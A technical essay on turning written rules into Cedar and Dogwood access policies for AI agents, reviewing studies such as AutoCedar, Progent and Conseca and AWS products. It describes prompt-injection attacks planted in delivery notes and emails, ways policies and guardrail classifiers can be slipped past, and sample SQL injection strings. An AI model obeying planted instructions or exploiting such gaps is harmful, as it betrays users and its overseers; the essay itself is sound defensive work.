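The researchers first tested AutoCedar on CedarBench, their set of 221 tasks, each with a schema and a list of checks. With either GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for every task, at an average cost of less than five cents. The loop keeps revising a policy until it passes the same checks that grade it, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 in one attempt without seeing the checks, 94 with the solver's plain findings, and all 100 when AutoCedar added instructions to tighten or loosen the policy.

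A better test used 200 cases with known correct policies. The researchers designed the rules with a language model's help and reviewed them by hand. A program compiled each combination of rules into a Cedar policy, and a language model wrote the same rules as prose. GPT-6-Luna then tried to recreate the policy from the prose. It produced an equivalent policy in 132 cases (66%) on its own and in 178 (89%) with AutoCedar.

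Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were runs that did not finish. The other 19 were policies that passed all their checks but were wrong because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of them, the floors required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies. About one in twelve of the policies that AutoCedar certified therefore allowed requests they should have denied. The rate could be higher for a real company's documents, since prose generated from a precise specification omits less. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

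They also used existing requirements documents for course-registration, conference-management and medical-records systems. They derived 316 requests with expected decisions from another group's annotations of these documents. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. GPT-6-Luna, used on its own, could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Nearly all of its wrong decisions concerned the medical system, where its actions and resources were too general to preserve the distinctions the rules depend on. On the other two systems, it decided 58 of 64 requests correctly.

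### Writing a policy in one attempt

A feedback loop needs a solver, a list of checks and several calls to a model. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), who also worked on AutoCedar, asked how well a model does in one attempt without feedback, and whether training helps. They generated 5,800 scenarios in 44 domains and kept 375 for testing. GPT-5.5 wrote the requirements as prose, and AutoCedar, running on GPT-5.5, produced the checks. A policy counted as correct only if it was valid and passed every check for its scenario, usually about seven.

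| Model | Valid | Correct | Correct after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.1% | 2.7% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 99.2% | 42.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fully trained | 99.2% | 46.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 79.7% | 28.8% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on examples | 99.7% | 46.4% | 73.6% |
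| Qwen3.8-27B, fully trained | 99.7% | 48.0% | 74.4% |

Almost all the policies from the two largest commercial models were valid, but about two thirds failed at least one correctness check. The policies more often allowed too much access than too little. GPT-6 Astra's policies failed 35.7% of the checks for excess access and 20.3% of the checks for excess restriction. Claude Opus 5's failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

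A typical mistake, adapted to the shop, starts from the rule that the agent may issue refunds only during opening hours, and only up to 500 dollars unless a supervisor has approved. A model might write two permits with these conditions:

```
when { context.isOpen && context.amount <= 500 };

when { context.approved };
```

The second permit lifts the 500-dollar limit, as intended, but also the restriction to opening hours. The ready-made checks find nothing, because each permit applies to some requests and neither makes the other redundant. The solver would catch the mistake only if someone had separately stated that the agent must never issue a refund while the shop is closed.

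Most of the benefit of training came from 4,386 examples of verified policies. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight policies for each requirement and learns from the difference between those that pass and those that fail. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, which happened for about a third of the requirements. The best of six methods gave the model a description of a failed check, with a counterexample where the solver had one, and let it try again. To teach the model to succeed without this hint, the method weights each piece of the new answer by:

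`p(piece | requirement) / p(piece | requirement, hint)`

This added four percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Zhou and colleagues trained each model once, so the 1.6-point gain, which amounts to six scenarios, could be chance. Showing a trained model its failed checks at inference time helped far more. One repair attempt with this feedback raised scores by about 20 to 27 points, whereas telling the model only that it had failed added a few points at most.

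The comparison with the commercial models needs caution because the trained models were trained on thousands of examples made by the same process that made the test, so they may have learned how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous sentences. GPT-5.5, which built the checks, scored 38.1%, higher than either newer commercial model, even though only 82.9% of its policies were valid. One explanation is that some of the other models' policies were marked wrong because they followed reasonable interpretations that differed from GPT-5.5's. Symbolic checks can't determine whether an interpretation is reasonable, and the researchers and a language model reviewed only a sample of the scenarios for faithfulness to the prose.

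Another result may matter more to a company whose tools rarely change. Zhou and colleagues built 1,408 scenarios around one imaginary organization with a fixed schema and six actions. The smaller model solved 20 of 256 new scenarios before training and 243 after training on 1,024 others. However, the new scenarios recombined familiar rules, and a shop with four tools is unlikely to have a thousand verified policies to train on.

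### Cedar rules for a medical agent

Neither study used the policies to control an agent. Mondl, Maisel and Brock, who work at the company Sondera, came closer in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026). They started from 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. GPT-5.2 had drafted the rules for an earlier study by Hong and colleagues, who wrote enforcement code by hand for 23 of them.

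Gemini 3 Pro translated the rules into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the syntax and schema and looked for conflicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the policies matched the prose. Claude Opus 4.7 added further rules from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of the agent. Cedar would have blocked at least one call in 30% to 58% of the ordinary runs, depending on the agent's tools and safeguards, and in 72% to 86% of the runs with adversarial prompts. Among runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the figure was 94% to 100%.

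Mondl and colleagues conclude that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the handwritten code does. The block rate is weak evidence for this, because a policy that forbade every change would score 100% on the runs with changes. Nobody checked whether each block was correct. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user to confirm a change first. In a replay, the agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so the study can't measure how much useful work the policies would have allowed. Only 15 of the rules traced to the prose blocked anything, although the situations that others cover may never have come up.

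The published policies show what a reviewer would have to notice:

- The prose asks the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The policy forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time, and a comment explains that 50 is a rule of thumb. The number has no source in the prose.
- Before prescribing, the agent needs the user to confirm an allergy check. The policy reads a field called `user_confirmed_allergy_check`, which other code sets when the user's messages match a pattern of words such as "checked", "verified" or "none". The Cedar rule looks clear, but its meaning depends on that pattern.
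- Two rules both require confirmation before a change. If the record of the session is missing, one blocks the change and the other does not apply.
- The set begins with a permit for everything, so any prohibition that the model left out becomes a permission.

The first three could pass through the loop, because the policies are valid and not empty. The ready-made check for permits that always apply would flag the last one, but the researchers included it on purpose.

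### From a company's documents to Dogwood

AWS now offers to translate whole documents into Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four steps. The service splits the document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. It translates the rest, then checks the syntax and names with Dogwood's command-line tools and returns any errors to the model for a limited number of further attempts. The loop lacks the solver check it has for Cedar, because Cedar's solver doesn't handle temporal conditions.

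Setting aside rules that the language can't express is a sensible first step, because a model that has to translate every rule might turn one of these into a valid policy that enforces something else. AWS gives the example of a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, which Dogwood can't express because it has no way to check the day of the week and no holiday calendar. The service also sets aside instructions to use good judgment and instructions to change a text instead of blocking it.

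Even a rule that Dogwood can express often leaves something for the model to decide. AWS shows the service's translations for a bank's customer-service agent:

| In the document | Left open | In the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on money "transferred" in 12 hours | Do failed transfers count? | Counts requests, so they do |
| A refund limit of 2,500 dollars | Does the tool count dollars or cents? | `amount <= 2500` |
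| No Social Security numbers in dispute descriptions | How certain must the detector be? | A default threshold of 0.2 |

If the refund tool counts in cents, the second policy limits refunds to 25 dollars.

Another of the bank's rules forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the last 15 minutes. The service turned this into a permit that requires the verification. As in AWS's trading example, any other permit for the same tool would let the agent skip the verification. The service used the safer form, a forbid with an `unless` clause, for refunds that need a supervisor's approval.

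The examples also lack a permit for the tool that verifies identity, and the agent could never make a transfer without that permit. A document written for human staff probably wouldn't mention this permission, because staff don't need permission to ask a caller for a password.

Another rule allows no more than three attempted refunds per account in an hour, and AWS says that refunds the engine denied count as attempts. But the policy counts `request` events, which AWS's documentation defines as calls that the engine authorized, so by that definition denied refunds don't count. An agent that kept trying after its third refund would get another one as soon as the oldest left the one-hour window, whereas if denied refunds counted, its attempts could keep it blocked. A reviewer who compared the policy with AWS's explanation of it would probably approve it.

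AWS advises authors to state whether they mean attempts or completed actions, whose actions to count, the length of the window, and the exact threshold. It returns each policy beside the sentence it was generated from, and concedes that validation can't confirm whether a policy matches what its author meant.

### What Greenlight proves

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a bolder claim for Greenlight, which AWS launched as a preview on December 1, 2026. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he says mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

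According to Help Net Security, a language model drafts rules from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight checks the rules for conflicts. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.

These rules are probably written in Dogwood, because both places that enforce them, AgentCore's gateway and the sandbox Strands Box, accept Dogwood policies, but neither Help Net Security nor ITWeb names the language. It is less clear whether the analysis covers temporal rules. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that the analysis finds combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. For the shop, one such combination would be permission to look up customers and permission to email outside addresses. A tool could find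 this pair without considering the order or timing of the calls, so the feature doesn't show that Greenlight can analyze temporal rules. Until AWS documents otherwise, a customer should assume that Greenlight's proofs leave out rules such as "five refunds a day".

Garman's claim combines two statements. The second, that an agent can't break a specified rule, is reasonable for calls that pass through the enforcement point, if the engine works correctly and has accurate data. The first is false if it covers the translation from prose, because a proof starts from the formal rule. If the document allows refunds of 500 dollars and the model writes 5,000, the logic guarantees only that the agent will never refund more than 5,000. AutoCedar's results show that this is a practical problem, since 19 policies passed every formal check but didn't match the requirements.

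AWS is more careful about another of its services, which translates documents into logic to check what chatbots tell people. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) explains that the results depend on how well the policy is defined. For the same service, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. That figure measures a different task, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim of no chance of misinterpretation.

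Greenlight also infers rules from an agent's past behavior, which ITWeb describes as a way to find rules that nobody wrote down. But past behavior can include mistakes. If the shop's agent has been refunding undated orders for months, this would look normal in the logs, and a model could propose a rule that permits it. The preview of blocked calls wouldn't reveal the problem, because the new rule would block nothing. The shop would also need to see which calls a proposed rule would newly allow.

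Garman starts his argument for Greenlight by observing that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Blocking a forbidden step prevents harm but doesn't complete the task, so the agent still has to find a permitted way to continue. At the same conference, according to Millward, Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to put such tools into use, partly because the partners know the customers' businesses. The claim that customers need help fits the evidence better than his other claim, because the hard part is working out what the rules should be.

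### Can people read the policies?

Human reviewers have to catch the remaining errors, so the case for Cedar depends partly on whether they can read it. Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar's readability with that of other languages, but they call the comparison subjective. Mondl and colleagues write that people without special expertise can easily read and write Cedar. They cite a report by the security company Trail of Bits, but judging by its title, the report seems to compare the security of policy languages rather than test readers.

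Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 participants a requirement, a request and extracts from two anonymous policies, one by AutoCedar and one that a model had written directly, and asked which policy handled the request better. Participants chose AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers, the other policy in eight, and neither in eight. They preferred AutoCedar's in 52 of 56 answers about medical records and 30 of 42 about a gradebook. In their comments, they criticized broad permits and schemas that lacked the fields needed to enforce a limit.

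This suggests that people can recognize the better of two policies when someone gives them a relevant request. A shop owner has a harder task, because she sees only one policy and doesn't know whether it contains a mistake or which request would reveal it. None of the three papers measured how well people do this, which would require planting errors in policies and counting how many of them readers find.

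Other evidence suggests that people may not check policies reliably. AWS's own pages contain a refund limit that excludes its stated maximum, as well as the bank's ineffective trading cap, even though their writers knew the languages and had time to check. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, most testers missed a plainly dangerous command. People review policies less often and more slowly than they answer prompts, so they may take more care. However, a survey cited by Vatsa and colleagues found that fewer than half of developers always check AI-written code before releasing it.

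### Aids for reviewers

Example requests can show a policy's effects to someone who can't read Cedar. A tool could take each number in a draft and show the decisions on either side of it. For the faulty refund policy, the owner would see:

| Customer | Refund | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5,000 dollars | Allow |
| Gold | 5,001 dollars | Deny |
| Silver | 80 dollars | Deny |

She can see that the first row is wrong without knowing Cedar. It would also help to write down a few requests and the decisions she expects before she sees the draft, so that it doesn't influence her. Examples are weaker at revealing a missing condition. If the draft omits opening hours, a refund that a supervisor approved looks fine until someone checks a request made at three in the morning, and a tool that takes its examples from the draft would have no basis for including that request.

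The document can supply those questions. When AutoCedar can't tell whether a list of allowed cases is complete, it asks the reviewer. The shop's owner can easily say whether anyone besides gold and platinum customers may have a refund, and her answer determines whether the policy must deny everyone else.

Showing each condition beside its sentence, as AutoCedar and AWS do, makes a changed number or a missing word easier to spot. It doesn't help with sentences the model skipped, so the reviewer should also see which sentences produced no rule. It also doesn't show how rules combine. In the opening-hours example, each permit looks like a fair translation of part of the sentence, and the owner can see the mistake only by considering both together.

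After the first version, reviewers can concentrate on what changed. A model that corrects one rule may also rewrite others. Cedar Analysis can show whether the new version is more permissive than the old one and give an example. AutoCedar reduces the problem by recording which sentence each condition came from. If the owner corrects one sentence, AutoCedar sends only the affected pieces back to the model and keeps the earlier approvals for the rest. It then checks the new policy against all the floors and ceilings.

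The solver can't compare temporal rules, but a reviewer can still test them on short histories, such as three refunds followed by a fourth, or an approval followed by two refunds sent together. Replaying recorded calls adds realistic cases, but the shop would have to add the fraudster's attempts itself.

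## Can permissions follow the user and the task?

The shop's staff use the agent too. Ben, a support worker, asks it why Maria's parcel is late. The shop's standing policy lets the agent look up any customer, because it might need any customer's record over a week of such questions. To answer this one, it needs only Maria's. If a fraudster has written an instruction in a delivery note to fetch other customers' addresses, the policy permits those lookups too.

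The shop could limit the agent by what it may do for anyone (`A`), by what Ben may do himself (`U`), and by what this task needs (`T`). A call would have to pass all three tests:

`allowed = A ∩ U ∩ T`

Suppose the agent may look up anyone but never delete a record, while Ben may open and delete records in the northern region, where Maria lives.

| Call | Agent may | Ben may | Task needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
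| Look up Maria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up Tom, another northern customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up a southern customer | Yes | No | No |
| Delete Maria's record | No | Yes | No |

Only the task limit protects Tom.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated how much such a limit adds, using 600 task descriptions for an imaginary company. Each description was labeled with which of 15 permissions the task needs. Giving each department's agent only the permissions that the department ever uses removed 27.9% of the exposure, with risky permissions weighted up to three times as heavily as safe ones. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

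That figure also counts permissions removed by mistake, and the model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of this model or of Claude Haiku 4.5 met both requirements. The permissions also cover whole tools, such as reading the database, so even a perfect prediction for Ben's question would leave Tom's record readable.

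### Acting for Ben without becoming Ben

Suppose the shop's marketing agent isn't allowed to see addresses, so it asks the customer-service agent for Tom's. The service agent is allowed to look up the address, so a check on that agent alone would approve the request. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that language models are especially prone to it because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

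To prevent this, the lookup service has to identify who made the original request. If the agent logged in as Ben, the service couldn't tell his actions from the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends explicit delegation instead. As *AI Identity* (2026) describes it, the agent presents its own credential and Ben's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token with Ben in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. Every service behind the agent can then check both.

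Naming both parties in a token doesn't limit its permissions to the task. These tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that expresses permissions as scopes such as `files.read`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a scope doesn't specify the purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, or when the task ends. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add details of a single transaction.

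Combining two parties' permissions takes some care in Cedar, because a request has one principal. If that is Ben, the agent's own limits don't apply, and if it is the agent, Ben's don't. The enforcement point can ask twice, once with each as principal, and proceed only if both answers are Allow. Alternatively, the shop can keep Ben as the principal and write the agent's limits as forbids:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deleteCustomer", resource)
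when { context.viaAgent };
```

The enforcement point would set `viaAgent` from the token's `act` field. It has to include the value in every request, or Cedar would skip the `forbid` policy.

Customers need different treatment from staff. Maria can't pay herself a refund on the website, so intersecting the agent's permissions with her website permissions would block every refund. The shop has to define what a customer may do through the agent, as `small-refunds` does.

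An agent may also pass work to other agents, which should not receive broader permissions than its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that enforce this cryptographically. In some of these systems, a language model chooses the first token's scope, and the cryptography can't correct a scope that is too broad.

### AWS's designs for users, memories and agents

In August 2026, AWS published a design in which the services behind an agent check the user's permissions. According to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*, AWS's example is an agent that serves both sales and finance staff. When an employee signs in, her token records her department. AgentCore checks the token before the request reaches the agent, and the agent's later requests carry the same information. The database then returns only her department's records,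 and Salesforce, which holds customer data, applies its own sharing rules.

The design is weaker for document collections, where a filter in the application selects the department's files. AWS recommends separate collections with their own IAM policies for companies that need stricter isolation.

AWS concludes that the agent's credentials are "inherently limited to the requesting user's permissions". That is a large improvement over an agent that can read everything. But if a manager is allowed to see both departments' data, her agent can see both too, whatever she asked it to do.

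The same approach now covers agent memory, the information an agent keeps between conversations. Without an access check, the agent might retrieve Tom's complaints while helping Maria. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announces that a gateway can expose 12 memory operations as Cedar actions. A policy can compare the owner of the requested memory with the identity in the token, just as the shop's rule does for customer lookups.

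The agent's side of the intersection can rely on IAM for Agents, an AWS service that gives every agent a verifiable identity. Inside IT reports that agents use this identity instead of, for example, an employee's permissions. ITPro adds that each sub-agent gets one too. The shop could then deny refund access to a sub-agent that only drafts emails. Someone still has to write that rule, because an identity alone doesn't set permissions.

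### A policy for each request

None of these designs blocks access to Tom's record while Ben asks about Maria. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that people can't write rules in advance for every task a general-purpose agent might receive. Their system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each request. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, which stays fixed until the task ends.

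The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and information the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted information included email addresses and file names but not the contents of emails, where an attacker could plant instructions. For each tool, the model outputs whether the agent may use it, patterns the arguments must match, and an explanation of these choices.

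In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deletion and allows sending only from Alice, to addresses matching `.*@work\.com`, with "urgent" in the subject. As printed, the address pattern has no end marker, so `thief@work.com.example` would also match. According to the explanation beside it, the recipient must be on the company's list, which is stricter than the pattern, so a person who read only the explanation would miss the difference.

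Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, five times each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 |

The evaluation also included a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A single attack gives no useful success rate. The strict fixed policy was also bound to fail, because every task required a change. A fairer comparison would have used an expert-written policy for office work.

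Conseca's fixed policy is a problem when the agent learns only partway through a task what it has to do. If Ben asks the agent to deal with whatever is in his supervisor's email, the model has to write the policy without reading the email.

### When a task policy may change

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task. Its rules allow or forbid tools depending on the tools' arguments, and they combine the way Cedar's policies do. But the rules have no principal, so they cover the task and not the user.

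A language model writes the first policy from the request and the list of tools. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver then compares the old policy `P` with the proposal `P'`, where `A(P)` is the set of calls that `P` allows:

`A(P') ⊆ A(P)`

If this holds, Progent adopts the proposal automatically. Otherwise the proposal allows at least one new call, so an approver has to accept it. The approver can be a person or a fixed setting that accepts or rejects all such proposals.

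If Ben also asked the agent to email Maria an apology, the policy might develop like this:

| After | Proposed policy | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | Look up Maria, email anyone | No earlier policy to compare |
| Looking up Maria | Look up Maria, email only her address | Narrower, adopted |
| Reading the delivery note | Also email the fraudster | Wider, needs approval |

Even if the delivery note deceives the model, the policy can't widen without approval. But the solver never checks the first policy, and in this example the agent could email anyone until the first update.

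Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defense and in 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

These results don't test the solver's guarantee, because the approver accepted every expansion. The low attack rates came from the policies the model wrote, and the first policy alone reduced AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. Among the automatic settings, rejecting all expansions gave the lowest attack rate. The rate was zero with human review, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make.

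### Independent tests of task policies

Outside researchers have found higher attack success rates, though Progent still helps considerably. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve its attacks over several attempts. These attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 7.7% of the time against Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that attack success fell when a small open-weight model wrote Progent's policies.

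An attack rate reflects only the calls the agent attempted. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested each defense on calls the agent might have made. For AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, it generated thousands of calls that the tasks didn't need, such as a payment to the wrong account. Each call had a weight from 1, for a harmless read, to 27, for an irreversible payment or action affecting someone else. Leakage is the share of the calls' total weight that a defense would allow.

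The table shows three of the five defenses tested, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, and two reference policies built from the correct solutions. AC4A is another system in which a model writes one policy per task.

| Policy | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 0.103 | 90% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| Progent without updates | 0.161 | 89% | – |
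| AC4A | 0.111 | 71.5% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | – | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| Right tools, any arguments | 0.355 | 100% | – |
| Right tools and arguments | 0.002 | 91% | – |

Limiting an agent to the right tools still leaves more than a third of the weighted risk, which confirms that permissions for whole tools are too coarse. Progent leaves much less risk without reducing the number of completed tasks, but still about 50 times as much as the exact policy. In one task, the agent had to change a rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed that change, but would also have allowed a rent of 0.01.

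Updates made Progent's policies tighter, but the test replayed the correct steps of each task, so it is probably weak evidence about updates that an attacker has influenced. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark calls as necessary or unnecessary. The rest follow from how Sharma and colleagues built the calls.

### Reviewed but wide, or narrow but unreviewed

A standing policy can be validated, checked with a solver and carefully reviewed by a person before the agent uses it. A task policy is created seconds before it takes effect, and a shop with thousands of conversations a day can't have someone review each policy. Language models also make many mistakes when they have only one attempt to write Cedar. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that malicious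 tool results could lead the model to relax those policies.

The same request also doesn't always produce the same permissions. When Sharma and colleagues repeated identical runs of Progent, any two runs agreed on 92.5% to 95.3% of decisions, so an auditor's approval of one run's policy would not cover the policy from the next run.

The case for task policies is that a wide standing policy always leaves Tom's record open to the agent, while a policy written by a model usually blocks access to it. If the model's policy can only remove permissions, its mistakes matter much less, because at worst they leave the agent with the access it already had or block something Ben needed. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with ones written by experts.

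### Keeping a task policy inside the standing one

Cedar's solver can check whether the task's policy set allows any request that the shop's standing policy set denies. If it finds none, the task's policy set only narrows the standing one.

The test is stricter than it looks. Suppose `S` lets Ben look up customers in `Region::"north"`, and the model writes:

```
permit (
    principal == Worker::"ben",
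    action == Action::"lookUpCustomer",
    resource == Customer::"maria"
);
```

This task policy would fail the check even though it looks narrower, because the solver considers every possible set of shop records. It would return one in which Maria lives in the south as a counterexample. To pass, the policy has to repeat the test for the northern region.

The shop can avoid this by evaluating both sets and allowing a call only if both allow it. This needs no solver, because the result can never exceed `S`, whatever the model writes. The shop can also let the model write only forbids, which can't grant access, and add them to the standing set. A solver is still useful for detecting, before the task starts, that the model's policies allow more than the standing set does.

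Progent comes close but uses its solver only to compare each task policy with the previous one. It also supports standing policies, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. They claim that the combination never allows more than the generic policy does, but their algorithm doesn't support this. It checks the generic policy first and uses the task policy only if no generic rule matches. The only firm limits are therefore the generic rules that forbid an action. The task policy can allow email if no generic rule covers it, and it can't restrict customer lookups to Maria if the generic policy allows all of them.

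Conseca doesn't compare its policies with a standing policy, and neither do the checks that Mondl and colleagues describe. Vatsa and colleagues make this comparison by checking a policy against its ceilings, but they use it to write standing policies from requirements. Noyan's design keeps each task within its department's permissions by requiring every source to agree, rather than by using a solver.

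For Ben's work, the shop may not need a model to write policies at all. If each question arrives as a ticket that names a customer, a person can write and review one rule:

```
permit (
    principal is Worker,
    action == Action::"lookUpCustomer",
    resource is Customer
)
when {
    resource == context.ticketCustomer &&
    resource in principal.region
};
```

The ticket system, not the agent, has to supply `ticketCustomer`, and no other permit may cover lookups. The agent can then open Maria's record only while handling her ticket, and Tom's only while handling his. This works because the shop knows its few kinds of task in advance. An assistant that might plan a trip and then sort invoices has no ticket that defines its limits.

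## What harm can permitted tool calls still do?

Suppose Ben's agent works under the ticket rule, all its calls pass through the gateway, and every policy does what the shop intended. The agent looks up Maria's order, misreads the tracking record and emails her that her lost parcel will arrive tomorrow. The engine allows both the lookup and the email, and Maria waits at home for a parcel that doesn't come.

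### Judging the text of an email

A Cedar policy can require the email to go to Maria's own address, but it can't check whether the message is true, because Cedar treats the body as a string of characters. A policy could use the `like` operator to block "your refund is guaranteed", but it would still allow "you will definitely get your money back".

On June 17, 2026, AWS added content filters to AgentCore's policies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the filters can scan the inputs of every call to a tool, agent or model behind the gateway, and the outputs of every authorized action. They check for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information.

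Each filter is a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category and returns a score from 0 to 1. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, shows how a policy uses the score. For the shop's email tool, such a policy could be:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_email",
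    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop-gateway>"
)
when guardrails {
    BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
        ["PHONE", "PASSWORD"], [context.input.body])
        .maxConfidenceScore()
        .greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The service sends the email's body to the classifier and gives the engine the two scores. If either score exceeds 0.2, the forbid policy applies. The default threshold is 0.2 for sensitive information and harmful content, and 0.4 for prompt attacks.

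AWS also added a third effect, `suppressOutput`, alongside `permit` and `forbid`. A policy with this effect checks a tool's result after the tool has run and can withhold it from the agent. The shop could use this to keep a suspicious delivery note from reaching the model. It would help less with refunds, because the money would already have been sent. The agent might even mistake the missing result for a failure and issue the refund again.

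These filters can catch content that no text pattern would, but they can't check whether the content suits the situation. A phone-number filter could block an email that confirms Maria's own number to her, but allow one that tells her Tom lives in the red house opposite the school. None of the categories Jinno lists covers false statements. A filter would need the shop's records as well as the email to detect a false statement.

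### What a score does to the guarantee

AWS promotes Cedar partly because identical requests always get the same decision. In one of Jinno's tests, the gateway received the same threat in Japanese four times and blocked it three times. Jinno suspects that the score varied around the threshold. Cedar still makes the same decision for a given score, but the same email may get different scores.

Four requests are too few to establish an error rate. But if each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of passing, a fraudster who tried five times would succeed at least once 76% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more attempts but also block more legitimate emails. According to Jinno, AWS's documentation suggests recording scores in log-only mode before choosing a threshold.

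A solver could treat the score as an unknown number and prove that the policies refuse every email scoring above 0.2, but it couldn't determine which emails those are. The shop can limit the effect on its other proofs by using scores only in forbid policies. A forbid can only remove permissions, so a proof that the agent never refunds 500 dollars or more stays valid however badly the classifier performs. A proof that gold customers can always get small refunds would no longer hold, because a false alarm could block one. If a permit policy relied on the score, a scoring error could also grant access.

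The filters handle errors differently from ordinary Cedar policies. When Jinno wrote one filter policy for two targets, the service couldn't find a required attribute for one of them and refused every request to that target, including harmless ones. Ordinary Cedar would have skipped the forbid policy that caused the error.

For routine messages, the shop can avoid the problem by giving the agent a tool that accepts only an order number and writes the email from the shop's records. The agent then can't invent a delivery date, though it also can't answer an unusual question.

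### Tools that accept commands as text

Some tools take nothing but free text. Suppose the shop replaces its lookup tool with `run_query`, which sends any SQL query, a command in the standard language for databases, to the customer database. To keep the agent from changing data, a policy permits only queries that begin with `SELECT`. All three of these do:

```
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE id = 'maria'
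SELECT email FROM customers WHERE id = 'maria' OR 1 = 1
SELECT 1; DELETE FROM customers
```

The first returns Maria's address. The second returns everyone's, because `1 = 1` is true for every customer. The third deletes all the customers if the database accepts two commands at once. A `forbid` rule matching `*DELETE*` would miss `delete` in lower case, which means the same in SQL, and would block a harmless search for customer messages containing the word "DELETE".

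Even a complete understanding of a command's text may not be enough to tell whether the command is harmful. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with shell commands, which control a computer through typed text. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a secret inventory, and then runs the identical upload command again, which leaks the inventory.

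Tether finds out what a command does by running it. It gives the command a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds its outgoing network traffic. From this record, Tether infers which files the command read, wrote or tried to upload. It keeps the changes and releases the traffic only if the policy permits every inferred action. Tether also marks each file as public or sensitive and applies the same mark to any copy, so it can block the upload of a copied sensitive file.

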